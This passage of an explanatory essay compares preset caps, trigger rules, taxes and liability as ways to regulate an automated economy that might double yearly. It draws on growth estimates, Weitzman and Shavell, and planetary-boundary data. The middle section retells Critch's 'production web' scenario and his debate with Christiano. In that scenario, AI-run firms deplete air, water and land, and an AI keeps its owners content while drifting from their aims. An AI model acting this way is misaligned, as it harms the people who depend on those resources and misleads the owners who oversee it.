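# Preset caps on planetary resource use compared with reactive regulation for automated economies

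## Two ways to limit a fast-growing machine economy

In an automated economy, machines would do the physical and mental work, including building more machines. No such economy exists today, but some early estimates have its industry doubling in size about once a year, where it now takes decades. Growing industry generally uses more energy, gives off more heat and takes up more land. If industry doubling at that rate used a quarter of the water a region could safely spare, and its water use grew in step with its output, it would use all of it two years later. A regulator who waited to see the damage before acting might therefore act too late.

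Much ordinary regulation is reactive, meaning that a government makes or tightens rules after someone has detected a harm. A town, for example, installs traffic lights at a junction after a run of crashes. The main advantage of this approach is that it avoids the burden of guarding against harms that never occur. A preset cap is a binding limit on a measured quantity, which the regulator fixes before the quantity reaches a harmful level. A fire code's limit on the number of people in a theatre is a preset cap, and it applies every night, whether or not there is a fire. A trigger rule falls between the two. It is a response that the parties agree in advance and that takes effect automatically when a measured quantity reaches a stated level, such as a hosepipe ban that starts once a reservoir falls to a certain mark. Somebody must still read the gauge, but nobody has to debate whether to impose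 the ban after the reading.

### Why labour sets the pace today

Factories cannot multiply much faster than the supply of people to run them. A second car plant is of little use without a second workforce, and nobody can manufacture workers. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, while most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) Once robots and AI systems could fill every job in a plant, factories could produce their own workers. Owners could then put most of their output back into building capacity, and growth would compound.

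Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe such artificial labour as "labour-like in production, and capital-like in accumulation". It does a worker's job, but an investor can own it and order more of it. Their model also includes a financial limit on growth that purely physical estimates leave out. During the transition, part of the investment comes from savings out of wages, and automation can shrink wages, so a fast enough wave of automation could cut off its own funding. Automation sustains itself only when the income from machines yields enough saving to maintain them and pay for the next round of expansion, a point Edhan and Hellman call breakaway.

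The automation also has to be complete, or close to it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates a known result from growth theory that rapid progress in some tasks cannot keep the whole economy growing fast while other essential tasks still depend on people. Binder thinks this matters less than it seems to. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers displaced from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short again. Moving workers postpones the constraint more than it removes it, and the argument relies on engineers automating the last tasks in the meantime, which Binder considers probable.

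### How fast it could grow

Binder's estimate comes from input-output tables, the government's accounts of what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Together they show what is needed to make a tonne of steel and to build the steelworks.

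The calculation then asks how fast this whole system could copy itself if none of its output went to consumers. Every industry's product has three possible uses. Other industries use some of it up, some of it replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest becomes new equipment. If all industries grow together at a rate g, the new equipment each year must equal g times the existing stock, so that

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

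Here x lists the output of each industry, A gives the inputs that a unit of output uses up, D gives the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B gives the stock of equipment that a unit of output requires. Human labour does not appear in the equation, and robots and computer chips are treated as products like any other. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest g that such a system can sustain and the mix of industries that sustains it. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by g.

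For the United States, the growth rate g is about 0.56 a year if factories keep their present hours and 0.79 if they run around the clock, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, part of the technical series behind Binder's article. At those rates, output doubles in roughly fifteen months and ten and a half months respectively, which is why the round figure is one doubling a year. This is growth in physical output, because prices would shift too much for GDP to be meaningful.

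Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, though Binder still finds it well under two years. An economy that gave half its output to people instead of new factories would double every 20 months. One that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead of fossil fuels would need closer to two years at today's costs. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* also considers production methods that are not designed around people, which would shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. Machines would not need offices, could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and could revive older methods that took many workers and little machinery. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers may suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five. This estimate is less certain than the first because it combines several uncertain effects and does not include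 a new calculation of the cost of depleting mines and wells.

The machine economy could not grow at full speed from the start. The present economy produces many consumer goods and services but comparatively few of the machine tools and metals needed to build more factories, so it would first have to reorganize around producing them. In the model, machinery and metal output double within months because they start so small. Electricity output doubles last because power generation is already a large industry and expanding it takes a great deal of capital. With half of output saved and a six-month construction lag, the model gives 4.3 years for electricity's first doubling and 2.3 for its second.

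A regulator could easily misread that sequence. Electricity use is a natural thing to watch, and a doubling in four years, or growth of about 19% a year, would look like a remarkable but familiar kind of boom. In the model, the next doubling takes only two years, half as long as a regulator would expect from the previous one.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure by rougher means in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. American factories add about one dollar of value each year for every two dollars of plant, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They cut this to a year or less because they expected AI managers to get more out of the same equipment. They also estimated how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 worth of work a year earns back its price in five months.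 At that pace, the robots would have to build new factories in weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthened the estimate to between one and two years, then shortened it to about one because AI would also replace the human planning and management that go into building a robot.

They expect growth to speed up from there. As manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply, the growth rate might double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. They take days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for the stock, by analogy with how fast fruit flies and rats can multiply.

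Forethought calls this work a rough research note and expresses less confidence than usual in its methods. The growth-rate calculation leaves out resource limits, and a single type of equipment that stayed expensive could hold back the rest. The starting figure also changes from about a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first of their two methods, so their agreement with Binder is less reassuring than it looks.

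Both estimates assume full automation without showing that it will happen. Binder notes that the factories and machines it would require "do not yet exist". Economists who forecast far slower growth mostly reject the premise, and they may be right. But the estimates do show, fairly robustly in Binder's case, that if machines could do all the work, the physical structure of industry would permit growth far faster than any regulator has dealt with.

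Material shortages would not raise prices enough to hold industry back before it did serious harm, so they could not replace regulation. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, and even large increases in its costs slow growth very little. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but coal and gas would last much longer. Binder considers the climate the real limit on their use, but buyers do not pay for climate damage when they buy the fuel. Binder also doubts that governments could stop such an economy altogether, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be vastly richer than one that refused them. A cap on heat or land would be less restrictive than a ban, at least until industry reached the cap.

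### Harm that nobody intends

Fast growth is not harmful in itself, and much of this output could go into houses and hospitals. The best-known account of how it might cause unintended harm is the "production web", a story that the AI researcher Andrew Critch published in 2021. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, gives a later version.

The scenario begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works well, so managers hand over more and more of their work, and firms that keep people in the process lose business to firms that automate fully. Automated companies prefer to deal with each other because they respond faster. In time, a group of them in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need. People are better off for a while because goods are cheap.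 But the group no longer depends on human workers or customers, so nothing in the trade itself protects resources that people need and machines do not. Auditors find no paper trail they can follow. Arable land, drinking water and eventually atmospheric oxygen run down. By the time everyone agrees on the cause, people rely on the same companies for their basic needs, and the best possible outcome is a shutdown followed by decades of hardship.

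This is fiction, and it shows a possible route but not how likely it is. Critch and Russell also give a small real precedent. In the "flash crash" of 2010, unplanned interactions between many firms' trading programs knocked more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage. Reactive regulation suits that sort of harm, but is much less suited to the loss of farmland or groundwater, which can take generations to recover.

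Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their operators want), raised a central objection to the 2021 version. If each company's AI really serves its shareholders, who need air and water, it should secure these for them or at least explain to the board where things are heading. On this view, the story assumes without saying so that the machines have stopped obeying their owners, and the remedy is to fix that. Christiano also doubted that competition would penalize restraint very heavily. If the average investor reinvested 99% of income, someone who reinvested only 95% would still hold roughly half of their original share after the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. Keeping people alive and comfortable would take very little of a rich machine economy's resources.

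Critch replied that the failure lies in bargaining between companies and need not involve disobedient AI. Each board would like its automated chief executive to check in more often, but check-ins are slow and rivals are skipping them, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without asking. The AI may well warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to continue anyway. Every board wants the others to slow down, but none can get them to agree. The exchange ended with Christiano still disagreeing. He considers a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while moving steadily away from what they want a textbook case of misalignment.

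Critch has since become more pessimistic. In *My Theory of Change for Working in AI Healthtech*, he estimates about a 50% chance that people gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out through pollution, resource depletion or war, on top of a 35% chance that they lose control of the first powerful systems outright. These are personal judgements with no calculation that others could check, and readers objected to them. One argued that AI capable of all this would probably kill people by some quicker means first. Another pointed out that most people in power would strongly oppose human extinction, so the harder problem might be agreeing that it was happening.

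Christiano conceded in passing that a faithful AI does not automatically succeed at bargaining, and this matters more to the choice between caps and reactive regulation than the dispute over the word "aligned". A company's AI may look after its owners perfectly and still be unable to protect the air they share with everyone else unless other companies hold back too. A cap that binds all companies at once is the agreement that Critch's boards cannot reach by themselves, and Christiano's loyal AIs would have good reason to recommend it. The people in the production web do eventually try to agree on limits, but they begin only after the evidence has convinced everybody, when they can no longer live without the factories they want to restrain.

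## When waiting for evidence of harm is too slow

Whether regulators can afford to wait depends on how much an activity grows while they respond. Suppose a harm rises in step with some industrial activity that doubles every T years. Let D be the level of harm that instruments could first detect, and C the level at which it becomes catastrophic. The response delay, L, is the time from the moment the harm reaches D until the activity stops growing. In that time the activity grows by a factor of 2^(L/T), so the harm peaks at D × 2^(L/T). Reactive regulation keeps the peak below C only if

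L < T × log₂(C/D)

The last term is the number of doublings between the first detectable harm and catastrophe. If catastrophe occurs at ten times the detectable level, there are 3.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth during a five-year delay | Longest safe delay if C is ten times D |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.12 times | 100 years |
| 10 years | 1.4 times | 33 years |
| 2 years | 5.7 times | 6.6 years |
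| 1 year | 32 times | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 1,024 times | 1.7 years |

Five years is fairly quick for regulators to respond to a large problem. The treaty to protect the ozone layer came thirteen years after the first scientific warning. If a problem grows in proportion to an economy that doubles every 30 years, it will be 12% larger by the time a regulator responds five years later. If the economy doubles every year, the same delay leaves the regulator with a problem 32 times as large.

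Better instruments add little warning time when the economy grows quickly. Detecting a harm at a tenth of the previous level always gives regulators 3.3 doublings of extra warning, but that is a century in the slow economy and a little over three years in the fast one. The doubling time may also shrink, as it does for electricity in Binder's model, which would leave a regulator who assumed steady growth with less time than expected.

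The condition allows too long a delay for harms that keep increasing after the activity stops growing. If the harm eventually reaches k times its level at that moment, the safe delay falls to T × (log₂(C/D) − log₂ k). For example, a solvent may take five years to seep from a factory yard into a well. The pollution in the well then reflects the factory's output five years earlier, and k is 2^(5/T). After output stops growing, the pollution rises by another 12% if output had been doubling every 30 years, and to 32 times its level if output had been doubling every year. If the response also takes five years, the pollution in the yearly doubling case peaks at about a thousand times the level at which someone could first have detected it.

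Other harms depend on the total amount of waste that has built up. When output doubles at a steady rate, half of that total dates from the most recent doubling period. If an industry doubled its output every year and then held it level, its accumulated waste would double in about 17 months. With a 30-year doubling time, this would take 43 years. In a fast-growing economy, limiting this kind of harm therefore requires cutting waste output quickly as well as stopping growth.

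### Where the time goes

During the delay, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to its cause, decide what to do, and get companies to do it. Suppose these stages take one year, one year, two years and one year, and the activity doubles every year. It will be twice its original size when someone notices the harm, four times when scientists agree on the cause, 16 times when the law passes and 32 times when the last factory complies. Shortening any stage by a year would halve the peak.

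A preset cap can apply before any harm appears. Scientists and legislators still have to work out which quantity matters and argue about the limit, but they do so while the activity is small. Some delay remains, because officials must measure how much heat or land industry is using, and companies need time to stop expanding. If these two steps together take a year and industry's use doubles every year, the cap has to be set at half the danger level to keep use below that level. If they take two years, it has to be set at a quarter. If use doubles only every 30 years, the cap can be set at 98% of the danger level for a one-year delay and 95% for a two-year delay, which is why people used to slow growth can treat a limit and a danger level as nearly the same number.

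Announcing a cap early shortens the time needed to comply, because investors will avoid starting plants they could not run. Regulators could also count plants under construction towards the cap. If plants take six months to build and capacity doubles every year, those under construction would raise capacity by about 40%.

A trigger rule removes less of the delay than a cap does, but it leaves only the time needed for detection and compliance. In the example above, that is two years, in which growth is fourfold instead of 32-fold. The gauge can be an early sign of harm, such as falling groundwater, and the response can be milder than a complete stop, such as six months without new permits. A trigger rule therefore suits cases where nobody can say where the danger level lies but people can agree on what would worry them. It is a poor choice for the slow-seeping solvent, because the damage is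 already on its way when the gauge moves. There is also a temptation to cancel the rule as soon as it takes effect, since that is when it starts to cost money.

### Fixing a quantity or taxing the harm

Economists have long compared limits on quantities with taxes, though seldom with growth like this in mind. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), considered a regulator who does not know what it will cost companies to cut pollution. Under a tax, companies cut until the next cut would cost more than the tax. If cutting turns out to be expensive they do less of it, and pollution ends up higher than the regulator planned. Under a fixed limit the amount of pollution is certain and the cost is not. In simplified notation, the advantage of the tax is

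Δ = σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

Here b measures how steeply the harm from one more unit of pollution rises as pollution increases, c measures how steeply the cost of one more cut rises as companies cut further, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating that cost. When b is larger than c, Δ is negative and the regulator should fix the quantity. A limit is therefore better when slightly exceeding the target does a lot of damage and cutting slightly more adds little cost. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't change this choice if it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs, because it then affects both methods equally.

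Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them is wasteful, since some could do it more cheaply than others. But offering a price for flights risks getting too few, which would be a disaster. Environmental thresholds, such as the amount of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming, present the same problem.

The formula contains no growth rate, but growth changes the values that go into it. Many economists prefer a tax on carbon dioxide because one year's emissions add little to what is already in the air, so the harm from an extra tonne hardly changes over the year and b is small. After several yearly doublings, the latest year would account for about half of the total, and that argument would be much weaker. A fixed tax also becomes less effective as the economy grows. Suppose that demand for some resource doubles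 every year at a given price, and that a 10% rise in price cuts its use by about 5%. To hold use steady, the tax would have to quadruple every year, while a cap could stay the same. The choice between them matters a good deal in an economy that doubles between annual reviews, though Weitzman remarked that it would hardly matter if planners could adjust continuously and producers responded at once.

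One of Weitzman's arguments for taxes also looks weaker here. When many companies have unrelated costs, a tax leaves the cuts to whichever companies can make them most cheaply. This benefit shrinks as their costs become more alike, which seems likely if they all run similar robots and AI systems.

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman compared a limit only with a tax at a single rate. They argue that the state could instead publish a schedule whose rate rises with total pollution, matching the expected harm at each level. A hard limit is equivalent to a schedule with a rate of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive rate beyond it, and harm rarely rises that way. Weitzman had dismissed full schedules as too complicated to draw up and understand, but Kaplow and Shavell reply that people read their income tax off a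 table every year. When many companies pollute, nobody knows the rate until officials have added up the total, but Kaplow and Shavell think this is manageable if the totals are published, say, weekly.

A supporter of hard caps could concede all this without giving up much. To publish such a tax schedule, the state has to estimate the harm before it happens. The rate then rises automatically as industry grows, so the schedule works much like a trigger rule. Near a catastrophic threshold, the rate would rise so steeply that companies could hardly tell it from a cap. Kaplow and Shavell therefore give good reasons to prefer a rising tax to a rigid limit where harm builds up gradually, but they give no reason to delay regulation until the harm appears.

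Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that each government does best for itself by using its own benefits and costs in the original test for choosing between a tax and a cap. A country that suffers a tenth of the world's damage may therefore sensibly choose a tax even where a cap would be better for the world as a whole.

### Paying for the harm afterwards

A government could also leave companies alone and make them pay for the damage they cause. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) lists four considerations for choosing between such liability and regulation in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the damage, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Companies usually know their own risks best, which favours liability. The risk that a company couldn't pay, or that no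 one would sue, often favours regulation.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), puts this into a simple model. Ideally, a company would weigh the cost of precautions against the full harm h. Instead, it weighs that cost against q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that victims sue and y is everything the company owns. A company with $1 billion in assets that could do $10 billion of damage and has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit therefore has reason to care about only $500 million, or 5% of the harm. Regulation avoids this problem, but a regulator who knows only the average risk will set one standard for everybody, too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Shavell's usual answer is to use both. Liability gives the riskier companies a reason to do more than the minimum, so the minimum can be lower than under regulation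 alone.

Fast growth has mixed effects on this argument. Companies whose capital doubles every year can soon pay for harms that would once have bankrupted them, although money cannot replace an emptied aquifer. But growth also makes distant penalties easier to bear. Such a company can cover a $32 million judgment due in five years by investing $1 million today. With a 30-year doubling time, it would need more than $28 million. Unless courts added interest at the machine economy's rate of return, liability would lose most of its deterrent effect. Lawsuits would also be rare if the damage came from thousands of automated suppliers at once, as in Critch's production web, where auditors cannot trace the activity.

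Liability has a practical advantage, as Shavell (2012) explains, because courts need to examine a company's conduct only when harm has occurred, whereas inspectors must check every company. This approach is worthwhile for ordinary accidents, but it depends on there still being people to compensate and on the damage being repairable.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The arguments so far assume the danger is roughly known. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology when nobody knows whether it will cause a disaster. In their model, each sector can switch to the new technology, which improves faster than the old one. If a disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors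 and add others as confidence grows.

A numerical example from one model of technology adoption assumes a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an average wait of 20 years before the disaster becomes apparent, and a 50% chance that a sector using the technology cannot abandon it. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for more caution in this model because the damage grows along with the technology, and because the future becomes so valuable that a short delay loses comparatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth calls for less caution.

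This result does not directly support caps in an economy that doubles every year. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in their example. Without that assumption, the value of the future becomes infinite and the calculation no longer works. The technology in their model also keeps improving while society waits, whereas a robot factory that nobody builds this year cannot build other factories next year. Waiting a year at the start would halve output at every later date until something else limited growth, so delay would sacrifice more than it does in the model.

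Learning about risk by waiting is still slow here. With Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, a year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk from 20% to just over 19%, while an unrestrained machine economy would double in size over the same year.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that waiting teaches regulators little, because many harms appear only when people use a technology, so slower adoption means slower learning. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of doing damage of 4 in each. Adopting it for one period loses 0.2 on average, but full adoption reveals whether it is harmful. If the regulator can then withdraw it, there is a 70% chance of gaining the benefit of 1 again in the second period, and the trial is worth about 0.5 overall. If nobody can withdraw it,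 the same trial loses 0.4. Gans accepts that irreversible adoption calls for caution from regulators who start out optimistic, but mildly pessimistic ones may still find a partial trial worthwhile for what it teaches them.

This is the best argument for reactive regulation, but the interval between the two periods weakens it in a fast economy. In Gans's model, the regulator can see the result and act on it before the next decision. With a five-year delay, an industry that doubled every year would be 32 times its trial size when the second period began. The argument is also weaker for heat, land and water use, which are physical. Gans notes that testing before release works well for physical products, as with medicines and building codes, and badly where the harm depends on how people respond. Engineers can calculate how much heat power plants will give off before building them at scale, though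 it is much harder to predict how an ecosystem will respond.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends running small experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. An automated industrial zone in one region, within a cap on total resource use, would be such an experiment.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about a technology both by expanding it and as time passes. The company cannot undo an expansion, and it cares less about the harm than society does. The regulator knows neither how the company learns nor exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. This limit is a ceiling on how far the technology may expand by each date, and the regulator revises it as evidence comes in. A company with private reasons to worry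 may expand more slowly, which also benefits everyone else. They also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This result is relevant to trigger rules, which regulators may be tempted to cancel when the restrictions start to hurt.

A speed limit changes a different term in the delay condition, lengthening T and leaving L unchanged. If regulators held industry to one doubling every five years, it would double once during a five-year delay instead of five times. The proof assumes that the ceiling moves as soon as the regulator learns something, with no time for argument or compliance, so a real speed limit would need to be lower than the ideal one.

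### What a cap could cost

The most obvious objection to caps is that people would have less than they otherwise could. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A cap that held industry to twice its present size would rule that out, unless companies learned to make far more from the same energy and land. Even a cap that was merely imposed too early would delay hospitals and houses, and some people would die in the meantime.

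Fast growth makes it easier to correct a cap that is too low, however. If regulators set a cap at half the safe level, they can double it when they discover the error, and industry will grow to the new limit in about a year. A cap at twice the safe level may allow damage that lasts for centuries. This difference favours starting low, but only if regulators raise the cap when the evidence allows. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that safety standards set in advance can also encourage investment when courts make mistakes, because a company that meets the standard has less to fear from an unpredictable lawsuit.

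Ignorance about the harm is a harder problem for caps. If scientists' estimates of a danger level differ by a factor of ten, a cap set at the lowest estimate may forbid nine-tenths of the safe output, while one set at the highest may protect nobody. Worse, a cap covers only the quantities that somebody thought to measure, so any system of caps also needs reactive regulation for harms that nobody foresaw. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, goes further and finds that liability and other measures taken after the event outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios.

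Caps also give companies a reason to lobby. If total land use or heat is limited, the right to a share of it becomes valuable, and established companies will ask for that right on the basis of past use. If they succeed, newcomers would have to buy rights from their rivals or stay out of the market. In an economy that doubles yearly, a company's share could depend for decades on its size in one early year. Governments could instead auction the rights for short periods, which would also raise money. Reactive regulation is at least as vulnerable to lobbying, since a company that has grown 32-fold by the time legislators vote has that much more to spend on persuading them.

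The last objection is that regulators may speed up as well. Satellites already detect forest clearing within days, and AI could help to trace causes and draft rules. Gans discusses a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for governments to license competing private regulators. These regulators would have a commercial reason to respond quickly, but also some reason to please the companies that hire them. If such changes cut the whole delay from five years to one, growth during the delay would fall from 32 times to two. Regulators would then react in time whenever catastrophe lay more than one doubling beyond the first detectable harm and the damage did not continue after they acted.

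AI would not remove all of the delay. Even if it can read a million sensors overnight, it cannot detect solvent in a well before the solvent gets there, and the companies under investigation would have their own AI to dispute the findings. People would also have to build the faster agencies before they needed them. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that if governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. The slowest stage may be the decision itself, because legislators and treaty negotiators can only debate at human speed. A government could let AI make that decision too, but it would presumably want to settle beforehand which readings should prompt action and how far the action could go, which amounts to writing a trigger rule.

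## Planetary boundaries: scientific limits that nobody enforces

A cap or a trigger rule needs a number, and Earth scientists have published such numbers for the whole planet since 2009. A planetary boundary is a scientific estimate of how far people can alter an Earth-system process, such as the climate or the water cycle, before the risk of large change rises. No law obliges governments or companies to stay within the boundaries, and the world is now outside seven of the nine. People who design caps or trigger rules can learn from how scientists derived these limits and from the 17 years in which nobody enforced them.

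### How scientists set a boundary

*Planetary Health Check 2025*, a yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), describes how scientists set a planetary boundary (Kitzmann, Caesar and colleagues, 2025). They start with a process that helps keep the whole Earth stable and choose one or two control variables, which are measurable quantities that track the process's condition. They then estimate a zone of uncertainty, the range of values within which dangerous change might begin. They place the boundary at the cautious end of this range and the high-risk line at the other end.

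Crossing a boundary raises the risk of disaster without making it certain. In *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* (Thompson, 2026), Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 revision of the boundaries, compares it to high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but does not guarantee one. Healthy blood pressure corresponds to conditions in the Holocene, the fairly stable period of about 11,700 years in which people took up farming and built cities.

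One control variable for climate is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which was about 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialization. Scientists put the zone of uncertainty at 350 to 450 ppm and set the boundary at the lower end, which allows a rise of 70 ppm. The concentration passed 350 ppm in 1987 and has now reached a record 426, Thompson reports. The rise so far is therefore about twice what the boundary allows.

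Carbon dioxide is only one of the gases that warm the planet, so climate has a second control variable, radiative forcing. This is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre of its surface. The boundary is 1 W/m² above the pre-industrial level and the high-risk line is 1.5. A standard approximation for the part due to carbon dioxide is

F = 5.35 × ln(C / 280)

where C is the concentration in ppm. At 350 ppm this gives 1.2 W/m², so the two climate boundaries roughly agree. At 426 ppm it gives 2.2. Total forcing is higher, at 3.1 W/m², according to Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), a companion to the 2026 assessment, because methane and other gases add more warming than airborne haze takes away. The climate is therefore still inside the zone of uncertainty by one measure and far beyond it by the other. Because the forcing boundary is in watts, it can also serve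 as a budget for waste heat.

The measure for the land boundary is the share of the world's original forest that is still standing. Scientists calculate it separately for tropical, temperate and boreal (far northern) forests on each continent (Tobian 2025). Globaïa puts the worldwide share at 64% for 2026, which is below the boundary of 78% but above the high-risk line of 54%. Earlier assessments put the share at 60% and the boundary at 75%. Forests have kept shrinking, so the rise from 60% to 64% must come from a change in measurement.

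Carbon dioxide has risen by about 2 ppm a year on average since 1987, and at that rate it would take 12 years to reach the high-risk line of 450 ppm. If emissions started at the level that causes this rise and doubled every year, and nature kept absorbing the same fraction of them, it would take just over three years.

Land could be used up as quickly. Farming and ranching account for nearly 90% of recent forest loss, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Land-system change*. An automated economy need not clear land for the same reasons, because machines don't need food. But if its factories, mines and solar farms initially covered an area equal to 1% of the original forest, doubled in area every year, and expanded only into standing forest, they would push forest cover to the high-risk line in about three and a half years and clear the rest two and a half years after that.

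### From three breaches to seven

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report, used a computer model in which the world economy collapsed when it ran out of raw materials. Sceptics replied that there was probably more to mine. *Ecological limits* recounts that when the modellers doubled the assumed stock, the economy still collapsed, this time from pollution. Relieving one constraint let growth continue until it met the next. Under a cap on carbon dioxide alone, an automated economy could similarly switch to solar power and keep growing, taking more land as it did.

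Johan Rockström and 28 colleagues covered nine processes at once in *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity* (2009). They judged that the world had already crossed three boundaries, those for climate, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. The count rose to four in the 2015 revision and six in the 2023 one, and ocean acidification made it seven in 2025. In 2026 all seven reached their worst levels yet, while ozone and aerosols (fine particles in the air) were the only two to have improved over the past decade, according to Hutchins (2026), in *Seven of nine Planetary Boundaries now at record breach levels*. These are Globaïa's readings for 2026:

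| Process | Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Carbon dioxide, ppm | 350 | 450 | 426 |
| | Radiative forcing, W/m² | 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Living world | Share of plant growth that people take | 10% | 20% | 21% |
| | Extinctions per million species-years | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Nutrients | Nitrogen fixed, million tonnes a year | 62 | 82 | 165 |
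| | Phosphorus applied, million tonnes a year | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
| Synthetic substances | No single measure | 0 | none | breached |
| Land | Original forest remaining | 78% | 54% | 64% |
| Fresh water | Land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
| | Land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 50% | 22.0% |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.85 |
| Aerosols | Difference in haze between hemispheres | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
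| Ozone layer | Thickness, Dobson units | 277 | 263 | 286 |

Corals and many shellfish build their skeletons and shells from the mineral aragonite, and a lower reading makes this harder. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) places climate, the living world, nutrients and synthetic substances in the high-risk zone. The other three breached boundaries are in the zone of increasing risk.

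Unlike the other boundaries, the one for synthetic substances is set at zero releases without adequate testing. Companies release new chemicals faster than anyone can test them, so scientists cannot say what total would be safe. A regulator could copy this approach for a new industrial process whose harm nobody can yet estimate, but this would also slow down harmless processes.

### What the breaches show

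Part of the rise from three crossed boundaries to seven reflects changes in measurement rather than ignored warnings. In 2009 the land boundary was a ceiling on cropland, and the world was within it. The 2015 revision switched to forest cover, which put the world outside a limit it had passed in the 1990s, according to Mongabay's *Land use change impacting seven planetary boundaries solutions urgent say scientists* (2024). The freshwater boundary began as a limit on how much water people consume, and scientists counted it as crossed only after they switched to measuring disturbed rivers and soils. For synthetic substances, they had no number in 2009. The underlying pressures did increase, but the count of crossed boundaries is a poor measure of how much.

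Most of these limits were also set too late to count as preset. Scientists published the 350 ppm boundary 22 years after carbon dioxide had passed it. We therefore cannot tell from the climate record whether an earlier limit, legally binding or not, would have restrained anyone.

Ocean acidification is a better test. In 2009 scientists set its boundary at 80% of the pre-industrial aragonite level, when the ocean was still within it. Governments had 16 years' notice and the cause was never in doubt, but emissions still pushed the ocean past the boundary. Even here, the crossing partly reflects a revised baseline. The 2009 estimate of the pre-industrial level was 3.44, which put the boundary at 2.75, and the present estimate of 3.57 puts it at 2.86. The latest reading, 2.85, is just below the current boundary but would have been within the original one.

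The two boundaries that the world has not crossed owe little to the framework. The ozone layer is recovering under a binding treaty that governments signed in 1987, and haze has declined largely because governments and industry cut air pollution to protect people's health. PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) calls the boundaries "guardrails", but nothing stops an economy at 350 ppm of carbon dioxide the way a guardrail stops a car. It seems safe to conclude that publishing a limit does not by itself hold back an activity from which many people profit, though this is little evidence against a cap with legal force.

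The revisions point to a difficulty in turning boundaries into law. Scientists should correct their estimates when the evidence changes, but a company building a factory needs to know what limit will apply when the factory opens. A legal cap would need a fixed definition and a settled procedure for changing it, which the scientific framework has never required.

### Disputes over the science

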